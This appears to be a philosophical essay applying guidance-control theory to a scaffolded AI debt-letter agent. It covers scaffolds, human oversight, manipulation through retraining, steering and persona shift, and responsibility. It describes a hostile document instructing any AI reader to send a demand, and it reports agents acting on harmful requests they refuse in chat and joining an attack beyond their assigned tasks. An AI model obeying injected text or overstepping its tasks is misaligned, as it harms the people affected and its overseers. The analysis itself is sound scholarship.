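Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe the scaffold as a layer between the model and the world that also structures the model's planning. In the letting agency, one cycle might go like this:

1. *Assembling the prompt.* The scaffold combines the agency's instructions, a list of tools, notes from memory and the results of earlier steps into one text. It adds details such as dates and sources.
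2. *Calling the model.* The model processes this text and writes a reply, which may contain reasoning and usually ends with a command, such as a request for the tenant's records.
3. *Reading the output.* The scaffold looks for a command in the agreed format. The model cannot search or send anything by itself, so a reply without a valid command has no effect outside the conversation.
4. *Using a tool.* The scaffold runs the search and receives the records.
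5. *Writing to memory.* It saves the result, perhaps with a note that the model has written for later.
6. *Repeating.* It builds a new prompt that includes the records and calls the model again.

A simple letter might take three cycles, one to find the records, one to write a draft and one to send it.

Developers often add other components, such as an *output check*, a rule that inspects each command before the scaffold carries it out. A helper model may summarise a long file for the main model or review its drafts. Some scaffolds also wait for a person's approval. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend matching the approval to the risk. An AI system could do routine work alone, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only advise when the risk is high. They add that people's choices must be able to change the outcome. An employee who sees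 the finished letter but not the file can refuse to send it, but can't refuse because of the hospital note in the file.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Many safety tests leave out the scaffold, describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will act. We could ignore the scaffold if the model responded to moral reasons in the same way whatever software surrounded it, but a test description usually states the morally important fact plainly, while an agent has to pick it out from everything the scaffold collects. They contrast a short prompt that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow with a workspace where similar news appears in a chatty email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The tenant's hospital note could likewise sit between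 a repair request and a parking permit.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures a "judgment-action gap", the difference between what a model judges to be right as an observer and what it does as the agent in a matching scenario. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such gaps widen sharply once models work as autonomous agents. If the scaffold is part of the mechanism, the observer's judgment came from a different mechanism, so the gap does not show that the agent recognised moral reasons and failed to react to them. The evidence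 for such a failure is stronger when a model working as an agent acknowledges in its written reasoning that an act is wrong and then does it anyway, as some models have done.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on largely the same questions without a scaffold and in three different ones. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. On average, two of the scaffolds lowered the models' safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third, which divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. The effects on individual models varied much more. On sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

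Dividing the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options, so many of the calls received a different question from the one in the test. Gringras also found that removing the options can change a score by 5 to 20 points without any scaffold, so some of the effect may come from the measurement rather than the scaffold. The models were also answering questions rather than sending letters. Still, the results count against the views that scaffolds make no difference and that they always make models worse, so we have to test the combination of model and scaffold that the agency uses.

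### The missing note and the blocked demand

We can change the letting-agency case so that Fischer and Ravizza's definitions give opposite verdicts on the model and on the scaffolded system.

In a version called *the missing note*, the search tool reads only the rent ledger, whatever query the model sends. Notes about hospital stays, deaths and other personal circumstances are in a correspondence folder that the tool never opens. If the note were in the prompt, the model would hold the demand letter, and it would respond just as well to a note about a death or a house fire. But the scaffold gives it only a balance and some dates, so the letter goes out.

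If the mechanism is the model, the search tool is part of its surroundings, and we may consider scenarios in which the note reaches the prompt. The model responds well in those scenarios, so it passes the test. If the mechanism is the scaffolded system, we have to keep the tool as it is while we change the file. The agent will then send the same letter whatever misfortune we add to the correspondence folder. It would detect a payment, because payments are in the ledger, but Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to some moral reasons. None of the moral reasons in the file can reach the model, so the system fails the test.

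In *the blocked demand*, the tool fetches the hospital note, but the model ignores it, as it ignores every moral reason. It writes the demand and gives the command to send it. A fixed rule then checks the file against the agency's list of circumstances in which nobody should receive a demand, finds the note and blocks the letter. The model fails the test because it would have tried to send the letter whatever had happened to the tenant. The system passes if the list covers an understandable range of reasons, since it holds letters back for those reasons and otherwise sends them.

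The opposite verdicts on the main model and the system don't depend on the rule being crude. One might object that checking a list is not recognising a reason, since a rule that looked for the word "hospital" would also spare a tenant who works in one. But the agency could replace the list with a helper model that distinguishes patients from nurses, and the verdicts would still be opposite.

In the case of the blocked demand, the rule's place also depends on which act we are judging. *Killing and letting die* explains that Fischer and Ravizza divide the route to a consequence into an inner mechanism that leads to a bodily movement and the world's response to that movement. If the model's command is like a bodily movement, the rule belongs to the outside world, like the bank that would have blocked the ticket buyer's payment. If the act is sending or withholding a letter, the rule is one of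 the steps that lead to it.

In the case of the missing note, the agent has an excuse whichever mechanism we choose, but the excuse differs. If the mechanism is the model, the agent is like a clerk whose colleague has secretly removed hospital letters from her files. She controls what she sends but lacks information she needs, so her excuse falls under the epistemic condition on responsibility. If the mechanism is the whole system, the agent lacks the required control. The clerk's excuse would be weaker if she had access to the correspondence folder and never looked in it. Similarly, if the tool could search that folder but the model never requested a search, the failure to look would be part of how the model decides.

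### Components and surroundings

We can use Craver's test of mutual manipulability to decide whether the search tool and the rule belong to the mechanism. The test is whether changing a part affects the whole and vice versa. Here we take the whole to be the process that determines whether a tenant gets a demand.

| Component | Does changing it change the decision? | Does giving the agent another task change what the component does? |
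|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Yes, if it starts to fetch the note | Yes, it looks for other records |
| Agent's memory | Yes, if its notes affect how the agent treats tenants | Yes, it stores and supplies other notes |
| Blocking rule | Yes, because without it the demand goes out | Yes, it runs only when there is a letter to check |
| Tenant's file | Yes | No, because the agent only reads it |
| Mail system | No, because the decision comes first | Yes, it has other letters to send, or none |

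The test puts the search tool and the rule inside the mechanism, which favours the verdicts on the whole system. It leaves the tenant's file outside, as we want, because the file supplies the reasons we vary.

But the results depend on which process we take as the whole. If it is getting a letter to the tenant, the mail system also passes. If it is the model's production of a single reply, the search tool and the rule are both surroundings, because the search tool finishes before that process begins and the rule starts only after it ends. It seems sensible to choose the whole according to the act we want to judge. The tenant's complaint is about a letter, so the relevant process is the one that settled whether she would get it. A company considering the same model for other software has good reason to judge the model's replies instead.

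It is harder to say whether a check is part of the mechanism when it finds nothing wrong. If the tenant had been well, the rule would have inspected her file and let the demand through, much as Black's computer monitors Jones and leaves him alone. But Jones can vote without a signal from the computer, whereas this scaffold sends a letter only after the rule has cleared it. The rule therefore contributes to every letter sent, as an employee would if she had to sign each one. A check that intervenes only when the model holds a letter back is more like Black's computer.

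Memory is a special case because the agent changes it. Suppose the agent once saved a note that tenants who mention illness usually pay when pressed, and the scaffold now adds this note to every prompt. The note belongs to the mechanism because it influences how the agent decides in general and is not a claim about this tenant. Two copies of the same software could then respond differently to the same file because they had dealt with different tenants. Helping to shape the mechanism would not be enough for the agent to own it in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

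### The anti-akrasia chip

A device can help produce an act that responds to reasons, but this may not be enough to give the agent control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control of an act if the process behind it responds suitably to reasons and the person has taken responsibility for that process. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, offers a counterexample (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment). In Ovenden's case, someone acts intentionally and meets both conditions, but Ovenden argues that the person intuitively does not guide the act.

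The argument assumes that having guidance control means actually guiding an act. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that they use the term only for an act that meets their two conditions. But Fischer introduced the idea with a driver who actually steers her car, so the conditions seem meant to capture actual guidance.

The blocked demand raises a similar worry. Suppose the agent has somehow taken responsibility for the whole system, including the rule. A responsive process of its own then spares the tenant, but it would be odd to praise the agent when the model tried to send the letter. The cases differ because Ovenden's agent intends the act, while the model commanded the opposite. But both suggest that we should consider what a component contributes as well as whether the whole system responds to reasons.

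Some outside safeguards leave a person's control intact. Someone who gives her car keys to a friend before a party has responded to the danger of driving drunk, even if the friend later has to stop her. But the letting agent did not arrange for the rule to check its letters, so any credit for sparing the tenant belongs to the people at the agency who wrote the rule.

### People and devices as one mechanism

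Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt guidance control to cover people who act through autonomous systems. They start from the demand, in debates about autonomous weapons, that humans keep "meaningful control" over the use of force. They note that Fischer and Ravizza mainly consider mechanisms inside one person's mind or brain. Drawing on philosophers who think that the mind can extend into tools, they treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the responsibility at issue is a human's rather than the machine's.

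They replace Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions with these:

- *Tracking* corresponds to responsiveness. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing* corresponds to ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

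Tracking takes more than getting the right result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If the agency's rule blocked demands to tenants with unusually long files, it might spare the tenant in intensive care because her file is full of medical letters, but it would not be tracking her illness.

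Involving a human is not enough for meaningful control either. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have it, and an employee who approves four hundred letters an hour is in much the same position.

How we judge the missing note depends on why the tool reads only the ledger. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage. They say the system tracks her reasons, bad as they are, and that she is plainly culpable. If the agency limited the search so that illness would not slow its collections, it is responsible for the demand in the same way. If the limit was an oversight, the system failed to track a reason the agency would have wanted it to track.

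In that case, perhaps nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Suppose the developer knows that the tool reads only the ledger but assumes that the agency's staff will check the rest of the file. The manager accepts responsibility for the letters but believes that the tool reads everything. Neither of them both understands the system and accepts responsibility. In a parallel case about programmers and commanders, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. They also hold that users have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult. So the manager might still be at fault for never testing the tool on a file that contains a hospital note.

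The mechanism could extend even further. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025), the "system" in this theory includes the social and legal arrangements around the technology, such as the traffic environment of a self-driving car. For the letting agency, it might include staff training and the complaints procedure. This breadth is useful to someone who wants to improve the agency, because any of these might need to change. It is less useful for judging one letter, because it makes the mechanism's boundary even harder to draw.

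### Whose reasons a system tracks

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, such as a belief and a desire. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers on meaningful human control have wanted systems to track people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons in a theory based on Fischer and Ravizza's have to be normative. An addict has a motivating reason to take the drug but lacks the ability to act on her normative reasons to stop.

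This reading causes a problem for anyone who uses tracking to identify who is responsible, because that method assumes that the people in control are the ones whose reasons the system tracks. Classical utilitarianism and many related theories hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On these theories, the tenant's illness is as much a reason for the developer as for the manager, and a system that tracks it is not tracking one person's reasons rather than the other's.

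Veluwenkamp considers three replies. Supporters of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they could then no longer draw support from Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use only the tracing condition to determine who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers this third reply.

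Alasti, in *Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, suggests how tracing could do this. A person can take responsibility for a mechanism and so make it her own, even if the reasons it tracks are not hers in particular. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's account of ownership, and it fits the letting agency case well. We can use tracking to ask whether the hospital note could have stopped the letter. If it could not, we can use tracing to ask who must answer for the letter.

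Kozlovski raises the further difficulty that reasons do not always favour one option. If the landlord would lose her own home unless the rent arrived this week, there might be no correct decision for the system to track. The letting-agency case avoids this problem only because we assumed that the tenant's circumstances give sufficient reason to hold the letter.

### Systems of many agents

A scaffold can also connect several models, and the group may respond to reasons differently from its members. Suppose the agency uses ten small models, each of which flags a demand letter for only one reason, such as a death, a serious illness or a disputed debt. None of them would satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's outside interviewer, who couldn't make sense of a model that would hold a letter because of a death but not because the tenant is in intensive care. If the scaffold holds a letter whenever any model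 flags it, the group responds to a sensible range of reasons although no member does. If it holds a letter only when a majority flag it, it will send nearly all of them, because few tenants have six of these reasons at once. The models are the same in both systems, so the voting rule must be part of the mechanism.

Conversely, a system can fail to respond to moral reasons even when every model in it responds to them. Suppose three capable models share the work, and each would hold the letter if it had the whole file and the decision were its own. The first has instructions to summarise the tenant's payment history, so it leaves out the hospital note. The second writes the letter from the summary, and the third checks the spelling and tone. Nothing we add to the tenant's medical records would change the letter. In Gringras's experiment, the scaffold that divided up questions lost the answer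 options in a similar way.

A model may also respond differently in a group than it does alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas in which someone must directly harm one person to benefit others. All six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussing the dilemma in pairs or threes than after reasoning alone. Human groups show a similar tendency, but the causes seem to differ. People in groups become more sensitive to outcomes, while the models became less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial. If three models discuss whether to send a demand, we should therefore test the discussion as well as each model.

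METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents cooperated to achieve things that none could have achieved alone, and joined an attack on another company despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. When an act depends on many agents, we may learn little from asking whether one of them would have stopped for a good reason, because the others might have carried on without it. To judge the group, we would have to ask whether one agent's objection would have reached enough of the others, and whether they would have stopped because of it. When we ask this, the agents' communication channel is part of what we hold fixed.

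## Retraining, steering and injected text as changes of mechanism

So far we have mostly changed the reasons and kept the mechanism the same. But people can also change the mechanism, and this can excuse the agent. Fischer and Ravizza compare someone under significant direct manipulation to a marionette. In their view, this is partly because a different kind of mechanism operates in such a person, as with Judith and Mary, and partly because she has not made that mechanism her own. They also think a different kind of mechanism operates when a device processes a person's inputs electronically. In an AI system, whether a new mechanism is operating depends on which candidate we choose as the mechanism, so whether the agent is excused depends on that choice too.

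### Four changes to the letting agent

Suppose the letting agent is careful at first and would hold our tenant's letter because she is in intensive care. After any one of these changes, it sends the demand:

- *Narrow retraining.* The agency trains the model further on a small collection of letters by its harshest debt collectors, and the model becomes callous in general.
- *Steering.* Someone with access to the running model pushes its internal activity towards ruthlessness while it handles her file. The weights and the text stay the same.
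- *A hostile document.* A neighbour who dislikes the tenant has sent the agency a letter, which is now in her file. It tells any AI system that reads it to send the demand and ignore everything else.
- *A persona shift.* As in the case of the thirty-fifth letter, an employee's complaints bring out the collector persona.

The table shows whether the same kind of mechanism operates before and after each change. Fischer and Ravizza did not write about such cases, so the verdicts extend their notion. We leave out the sampler because none of the changes affects it.

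| What we count as the mechanism | Narrow retraining | Steering | Hostile document | Persona shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | different mechanism | same mechanism | same mechanism | same mechanism |
| A single forward pass, as a particular calculation | different mechanism | different mechanism | different mechanism | different mechanism |
| A circuit, described by its structure | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
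| The model as the conversation stood before the letter | different mechanism | unclear | unclear | different mechanism |
| The persona | different mechanism | different mechanism | unclear | different mechanism |
| The scaffolded system | unclear | unclear | same mechanism | same mechanism |

### The disputed cells

If we identify the mechanism with the forward pass, every intervention in the table counts as a change of mechanism, and so would correcting the spelling of the tenant's name. That would excuse far too much.

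Whether a retrained system uses a different kind of circuit depends on how we describe the circuit. Beckmann and Butlin think that narrow training opens up pathways that the weights already contained, so the circuit behind the callous letter may be an old one that had rarely operated. It may be the same kind of circuit as before if we describe it only as leading from a tenant's circumstances to a decision, but it is a different kind if the description includes how much her illness counts.

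The row for the weights looks clear, but it separates two changes that can be identical in their effects. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some retraining amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers, b, to the network's activations on every forward pass:

h′ = h + b

If b is a multiple of a persona vector, this is the formula for steering. Suppose one engineer retrains the model in this way and another constantly steers it by the same amount. The activations match at every step, so the two versions respond to the same reasons. But if the weights are the mechanism, only the first engineer has changed it. It is hard to see why where someone stored the numbers should decide whether the agent has an excuse.

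If the mechanism is the model running on a conversation, whether steering creates a new mechanism is a matter of degree. Fischer and Ravizza's remark about electronic processing suggests that strong steering does. But a cup of coffee also alters how a person's brain processes what she reads, and we don't think it gives her a new way of deciding. To tell whether steering has created a new mechanism, we would need to know how much it changes the reasons the model responds to.

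The hostile document is a difficult case because it arrives as information but works as an instruction. Earlier we treated claims about the tenant as reasons, and directions about how to decide as part of the mechanism. If the model takes the document as evidence of what the agency wants, it is like a clerk who believes a forged memo. Her way of deciding has not changed, and her excuse is ignorance. If the document determines the decision regardless of the other facts in the file, a different mechanism seems to be operating. We could test which is happening by adding a report of a death to the file, or by making the forgery obvious, and seeing whether the letter still goes out.

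The persona shift counts as a change of mechanism in the fourth row because the employee's complaints affect how the agent treats tenants in general. If we said the mechanism had stayed the same, the agent's earlier care would count as evidence about a letter it wrote after it had stopped being careful. This is a reason to treat the agent's shift as a change of mechanism even if a clerk who becomes irritable over a morning still has the same way of deciding. The change doesn't automatically excuse the agent, because the new mechanism can still be responsive to reasons and the agent can come to own it.

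If the persona is the mechanism, it is unclear for another reason whether the hostile document changes the mechanism. The assistant might obey the document's instruction out of helpfulness, without any change of character.

The scaffolded system reads documents and holds long conversations as part of its normal work, so neither the document nor the persona shift creates a new system. This is a weakness of treating the scaffolded system as the mechanism, because the same mechanism then operates whether the agency or an outsider directs the agent. It is less clear whether retraining creates a new system, since it replaces one component among several. Steering would be part of the system if the agency had built it into its software as a safeguard, but not if an intruder did it.

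We cannot avoid these questions by talking about agents instead of mechanisms. Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer and Ravizza could ask how "the agent as he actually was" would have responded. Fischer liked the idea but worried that we would then need to say what kind of thing that is. The steered model shows he was right to worry, because we could describe the actual agent as the model with the steering or without it.

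### Long's objection and Fischer's reply

Manipulators may also be able to leave a mechanism unchanged and tamper only with its inputs. Long raises an objection of this sort in *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation*. Suppose a councillor is deciding how to vote on a housing plan, and someone secretly implants in her a strong impression that the builder is corrupt. She weighs it along with everything else and votes against the plan. Her reasoning responds to reasons, and she took responsibility for it long ago. If these conditions are enough, she is responsible for her vote, although it seems that somebody has used her.

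Fischer and Ravizza could answer, as they do for Judith, that reasoning with implanted inputs is a different kind of mechanism. But people constantly acquire inputs they did not choose, such as overheard remarks and half-remembered headlines, without acquiring new mechanisms. Fischer and Ravizza would therefore need to explain how implants differ from these other inputs.

In a 2012 reply that Taylor quotes, Fischer adds that the mechanism must "exhibit the appropriate capacity to evaluate the new input". If the manipulation leaves the agent able to scrutinise the input in "a reasonable and fair way", she may be responsible after all. The councillor could be responsible if she had the chance to ask herself why she suspected the builder and to look for evidence. In a gentler example of Taylor's, Daisy wants a bracelet for her birthday, so she implants something in her friend Amelia that will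 lead Amelia to buy one. Amelia thinks it over, finds the idea acceptable and buys the bracelet. Taylor holds her responsible, and treats advertising similarly.

The reply helps because we can often tell whether someone had a fair chance to evaluate an input without first deciding whether she has a new mechanism. But it assumes that the manipulators have left her judgment intact. If they also changed the standards by which she evaluates inputs, we could learn little from her approval.

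The letting agent has the best chance of catching the interference when it comes from a hostile document, because the instruction is there in the text. The agent could compare it with the agency's own instructions and ask why a neighbour's letter contains orders. If it usually catches such things and failed this time, it resembles a careless clerk. But it has a fair chance only if the scaffold labels which text came from the agency and which from outside, since even a sensible reader might otherwise obey the wrong person.

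In the persona shift, the agent has a fair chance at first and then loses it. When the employee starts complaining, the careful assistant can notice that the complaints are about other tenants. By the thirty-fifth letter, the collector persona may be doing the evaluating, and the persona experiments suggest that a persona can affect what a model recognises as valuable or true. The agent therefore had no fair chance if we assess only the last moment, but if we assess the whole conversation, it had one and missed it.

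Steering gives a model almost no chance to reject the influence, because it adds no text for the model to read and assess. A model steered toward harshness could notice that its draft was unusually harsh, but the steering would also affect how it judged the draft.

Retraining is the hardest case for Fischer's reply because it takes place before the conversation starts and changes the model that would have to do the evaluating. If asked whether it accepts its new callousness, the model might approve of it, but only by its new standards. Taylor discusses a similar case from Alfred Mele. Paul is a selfish father who would never borrow heavily to pay for his daughter's education. His mother secretly hires psychologists to change his values, and he suddenly wants to take out a large loan. Taylor denies that Paul is responsible for taking it, because the decision does not come from his own general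 power to respond to reasons, which the psychologists have warped. If even this improvement in his values undermines Paul's responsibility, then retraining a callous model to be kind should also prevent the model from deserving credit, at least at first.

Taylor's answer requires us to recognise the agent's own general power before and after a change. In a model, that power could lie in the weights or in the assistant persona, so Taylor's answer, like the table, depends on which candidate we choose.

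### Whether ordinary training is manipulation

If retraining undermines the agent's responsibility, we might wonder why its original training does not. Developers adjusted all its weights without asking it, and everything it now uses to evaluate inputs comes from those adjustments.

Robert Kane, who thinks that determinism excludes responsibility, raised the parallel question about people. Fischer and Ravizza say that an agent's history matters, so they must explain why moral education is acceptable and indoctrination is not, even though children choose neither. Kane thinks that anyone who traces an agent's history back far enough will end up requiring her to be the ultimate source of her decisions.

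Fischer replied that education and indoctrination are intuitively different, even if it is hard to say how. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), he adds that a theory can be helpful, though incomplete, without analysing this distinction. We can accept this for children because we agree about many cases, such as that teaching a child to share is not brainwashing. But we have no settled intuitions about training a network, so an unanalysed distinction is of very little use there.

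In an example of moral education that Taylor repeats from the 1998 book, a boy at a party gets excited and tears open the birthday girl's presents. The adults show indignation, although they know he is not yet fully responsible. By treating him as if he were, they help him learn that his choices affect others and that people will react to them. Fine-tuning is similar in that it also relies on how others react to what the model does. But the boy can see that the girl is upset and come to understand why he should have waited, whereas developers can change a model's behaviour whether or not it takes account of any such reason. Training that gets a model to consider tenants' circumstances seems more like education than training that only makes it produce approved phrases. Learning also changes a child's brain without her permission, so on this view the important question is what the training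 teaches the model to respond to, rather than whether it changes the weights directly.

Making an agent may also differ from changing one. Fischer reportedly thinks that someone designed by others at the start of life can be responsible. If so, ordinary training could leave responsibility intact because there was no earlier agent for it to interfere with, whereas the agency's retraining replaced an existing way of deciding. But according to Taylor, Fischer said in 2000 that if scientists manipulated a baby's brain before the baby became a moral agent, the baby would never become a person. The two views are compatible if the design in the first case leaves room for moral development and the manipulation in the second prevents it. We would then have to ask whether training leaves a model room for moral development.

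It is also unclear when a model's mechanism first exists. If the mechanism is the weights, the first stage of training already produces one, but if it is the assistant persona, it reaches its final form only after later training refines it. The same fine-tuning could therefore count either as interfering with an existing mechanism or as part of making one.

Fischer has another response to Kane, which does not depend on where training starts. In the 2006 reply, he compares responsibility to playing the cards we have been dealt. We do not need to have made the cards, and guidance control does not require control over what goes into our reasoning. Fischer can therefore call Professor Plum, the manipulated agent in Pereboom's cases, responsible but not blameworthy. Blameworthiness depends on further facts, such as how someone acquired her values, whether she could reflect on them, and how hard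 it was to resist her desires. Fischer suggests, with some hesitation, that a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse may likewise be responsible without being blameworthy.

On this view, the retrained letting agent might have guidance control over the letter and still not deserve blame, because the agency made it callous. Much less would then depend on whether retraining creates a new mechanism. But Fischer says that manipulation more intrusive and thorough than Plum's does remove guidance control, so the agent would lose that control if someone steered every word of the letter. David Zimmerman objects that a theory on which history matters should say which ways of acquiring values are acceptable. His objection is stronger for AI systems than for people, since developers can choose a model's values much more precisely than parents can choose a child's.

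Training can also shape what a model believes about itself, which matters because people own their mechanisms partly by seeing themselves in certain ways. Ishtiyaque Haji describes Ivan, whose beliefs about determinism have convinced him that nobody can fairly resent or praise him. Under Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, Ivan has not taken responsibility and so is not responsible for anything he does. Haji finds this troubling because Ivan's philosophy seems to have nothing to do with most of his actions.

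The problem is worse for a model, because a developer could train it to deny that anyone may hold it responsible, and so give it a permanent excuse. Training it to accept responsibility for everything would be no better. Fischer and Ravizza partly answer this by requiring such beliefs to rest appropriately on the evidence, which a belief trained in regardless of the evidence would not do. In response to a similar case of Mele's, Fischer later considered dropping the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of praise and resentment, while still requiring them to see that their choices have effects. This change seems sensible, because Ivan could then no longer create an excuse by adopting a theory, and the developer could no longer create one by installing a theory in the model.

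### Who answers for the letter

People can be responsible for what happens even when the AI system they use is excused. Fischer and Ravizza give the example of a drunk driver who runs over a child. He may have been too drunk to respond to reasons at the time, but we trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink, which he made when he could respond to reasons and could reasonably have been expected to know what might follow.

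Their rule connects two acts of the same person. We can extend it to the people who train or set up an AI agent, because choosing training data or connecting a mail tool also comes from someone's practical reasoning. That person can be responsible for the choice and its foreseeable results, whichever part of the agent we call the mechanism.

According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, a common rule of thumb for how much a person has to foresee comes from tort law and asks what a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen. She need not have foreseen the particular harm, as long as she was aware that her act created a significant risk of harming others. So the agency's manager need not have imagined a tenant in intensive care if she knew that a callous agent would probably hurt somebody.

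Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also explain why it can seem unfair to blame developers. If a human broker loses our savings, we blame the broker, but if an AI system does, we are more likely to blame the programmer. Yet programmers have limited control over a system that learns, and may not know which rules it follows. This is a reason not to treat every bad letter as the programmer's act. But a developer who cannot predict what a system will do may still be able to predict that it will sometimes do harm, just as a drunk driver can predict that he might crash without knowing which corner he will misjudge.

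Responsibility for what the retrained agent does usually lies with whoever chose the data and put the model back into use. Research has changed what that person can foresee. Before Betley and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, an operator could reasonably have expected training on harsh letters to make the model's letters harsher and change nothing else. An operator who does this today should test for wider changes. The developer shares responsibility if it offers retraining as a service without warning customers about the risk.

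Responsibility for steering lies first with the person who did it. The agency is also responsible if it carelessly left the running model open to intruders, and so is the developer if a weakness in its product let them in.

The neighbour who wrote the hostile document is responsible for trying to get the demand sent. But the agency decided to let a system that reads letters from strangers send demands without a person's approval. If the agency knew, or should have known, that outside text could redirect the system, responsibility for the demand also traces to that decision. The developer's share of responsibility depends on whether it told the agency how reliably the model resists such text.

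The employee whose complaints changed the persona is the hardest to judge. She was the agent's user, and people often complain to software without expecting it to change character. She is responsible if she wanted the agent to become ruthless, or if the agency had warned her that this could happen. Otherwise her complaints matter less than the agency's decision to write forty letters in one conversation and the developer's decision about how to test long conversations.

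### Shifting the blame

The choice of mechanism becomes dangerous when people use it to defend themselves. Suppose the persona shift led to the demand, and the tenant complains. The agency's manager replies that the mechanism is the weights, which the developer made. The developer replies that the mechanism is the model running on this conversation, which the agency's staff shaped. Each picks a mechanism that someone else made. Even if both descriptions are reasonable, neither shows that the person giving it could not have foreseen or prevented the harm.

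A manager might also argue that the agent responds to reasons, so it is responsible and she is not. This treats responsibility as a fixed amount that one party can take from another. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, Sam helps assassinate a mayor whom another cause would have killed at about the same time. They hold Sam responsible for the death, although he could not have prevented it. If another sufficient cause does not excuse Sam, the agent's contribution does not automatically excuse the manager. She may be less to blame if the agent was a competent decision-maker that she had good reason to trust, but she would have to show that she had such reason.

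The system's excuse can also leave nobody to blame. Suppose the developer had tested long conversations thoroughly and found no sign of a persona shift, the agency had checked the results, and the employee had no idea that her complaints could affect the system. If the agent is excused because a new mechanism that it did not own took over, perhaps nobody is blameworthy for the letter. Counting the whole scaffolded system as the mechanism would let us call the agent responsible, but we would be choosing the mechanism to get that verdict. It would also do little for the tenant, who can hardly get an apology or compensation from software. It seems better to accept that there may be nobody to blame for this letter and to ask who should put it right. Once the agency knows what happened, it will not have the same excuse for another letter like this.

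### Counting AI agents in law

The law has to deal with harm even when nobody is blameworthy. Arbel and colleagues (2025) ask how to count AI agents for legal liability. Beckmann and Butlin cite this work when observing that we hold individuals morally and legally responsible for their own actions but not for those of others, and that we may want to extend this practice to AI. To do so, we have to know whether two letters came from one AI agent or two.

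The number of agents depends on what counts as an agent. Suppose 1,000 letting agencies use the same model, and each runs ten conversations a day. If the model is the agent, there is one. If each agency's scaffolded system is an agent, there are 1,000. If each conversation is an agent, there are 10,000 new ones every day, and most have stopped running before anyone complains. To count personas, a court would have to decide when one persona had replaced another, such as when a helpful assistant had become a debt collector.

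Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer the scaffolded system. The tenant can find out which agency sent the letter, the agency probably has money or insurance, and it can change the software. These reasons don't show that the system is the mechanism that acts. A theory of control is about which process produced the letter and whether that process responded to reasons, while lawmakers must also decide who should pay and who can prevent the next case. In many countries, for example, an employer has to compensate people for harm that its employees do at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

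A court could therefore treat the agent as the same one after all four changes and order the agency to compensate the tenant each time. The agency might then recover the money from the intruder who steered the model or the neighbour who wrote the document. The law could also make finer distinctions than a theory of control would. A regulator might require new safety tests after any change to the weights, even one that turned out not to affect the reasons the agent responds to, because nobody could know that before running the tests.
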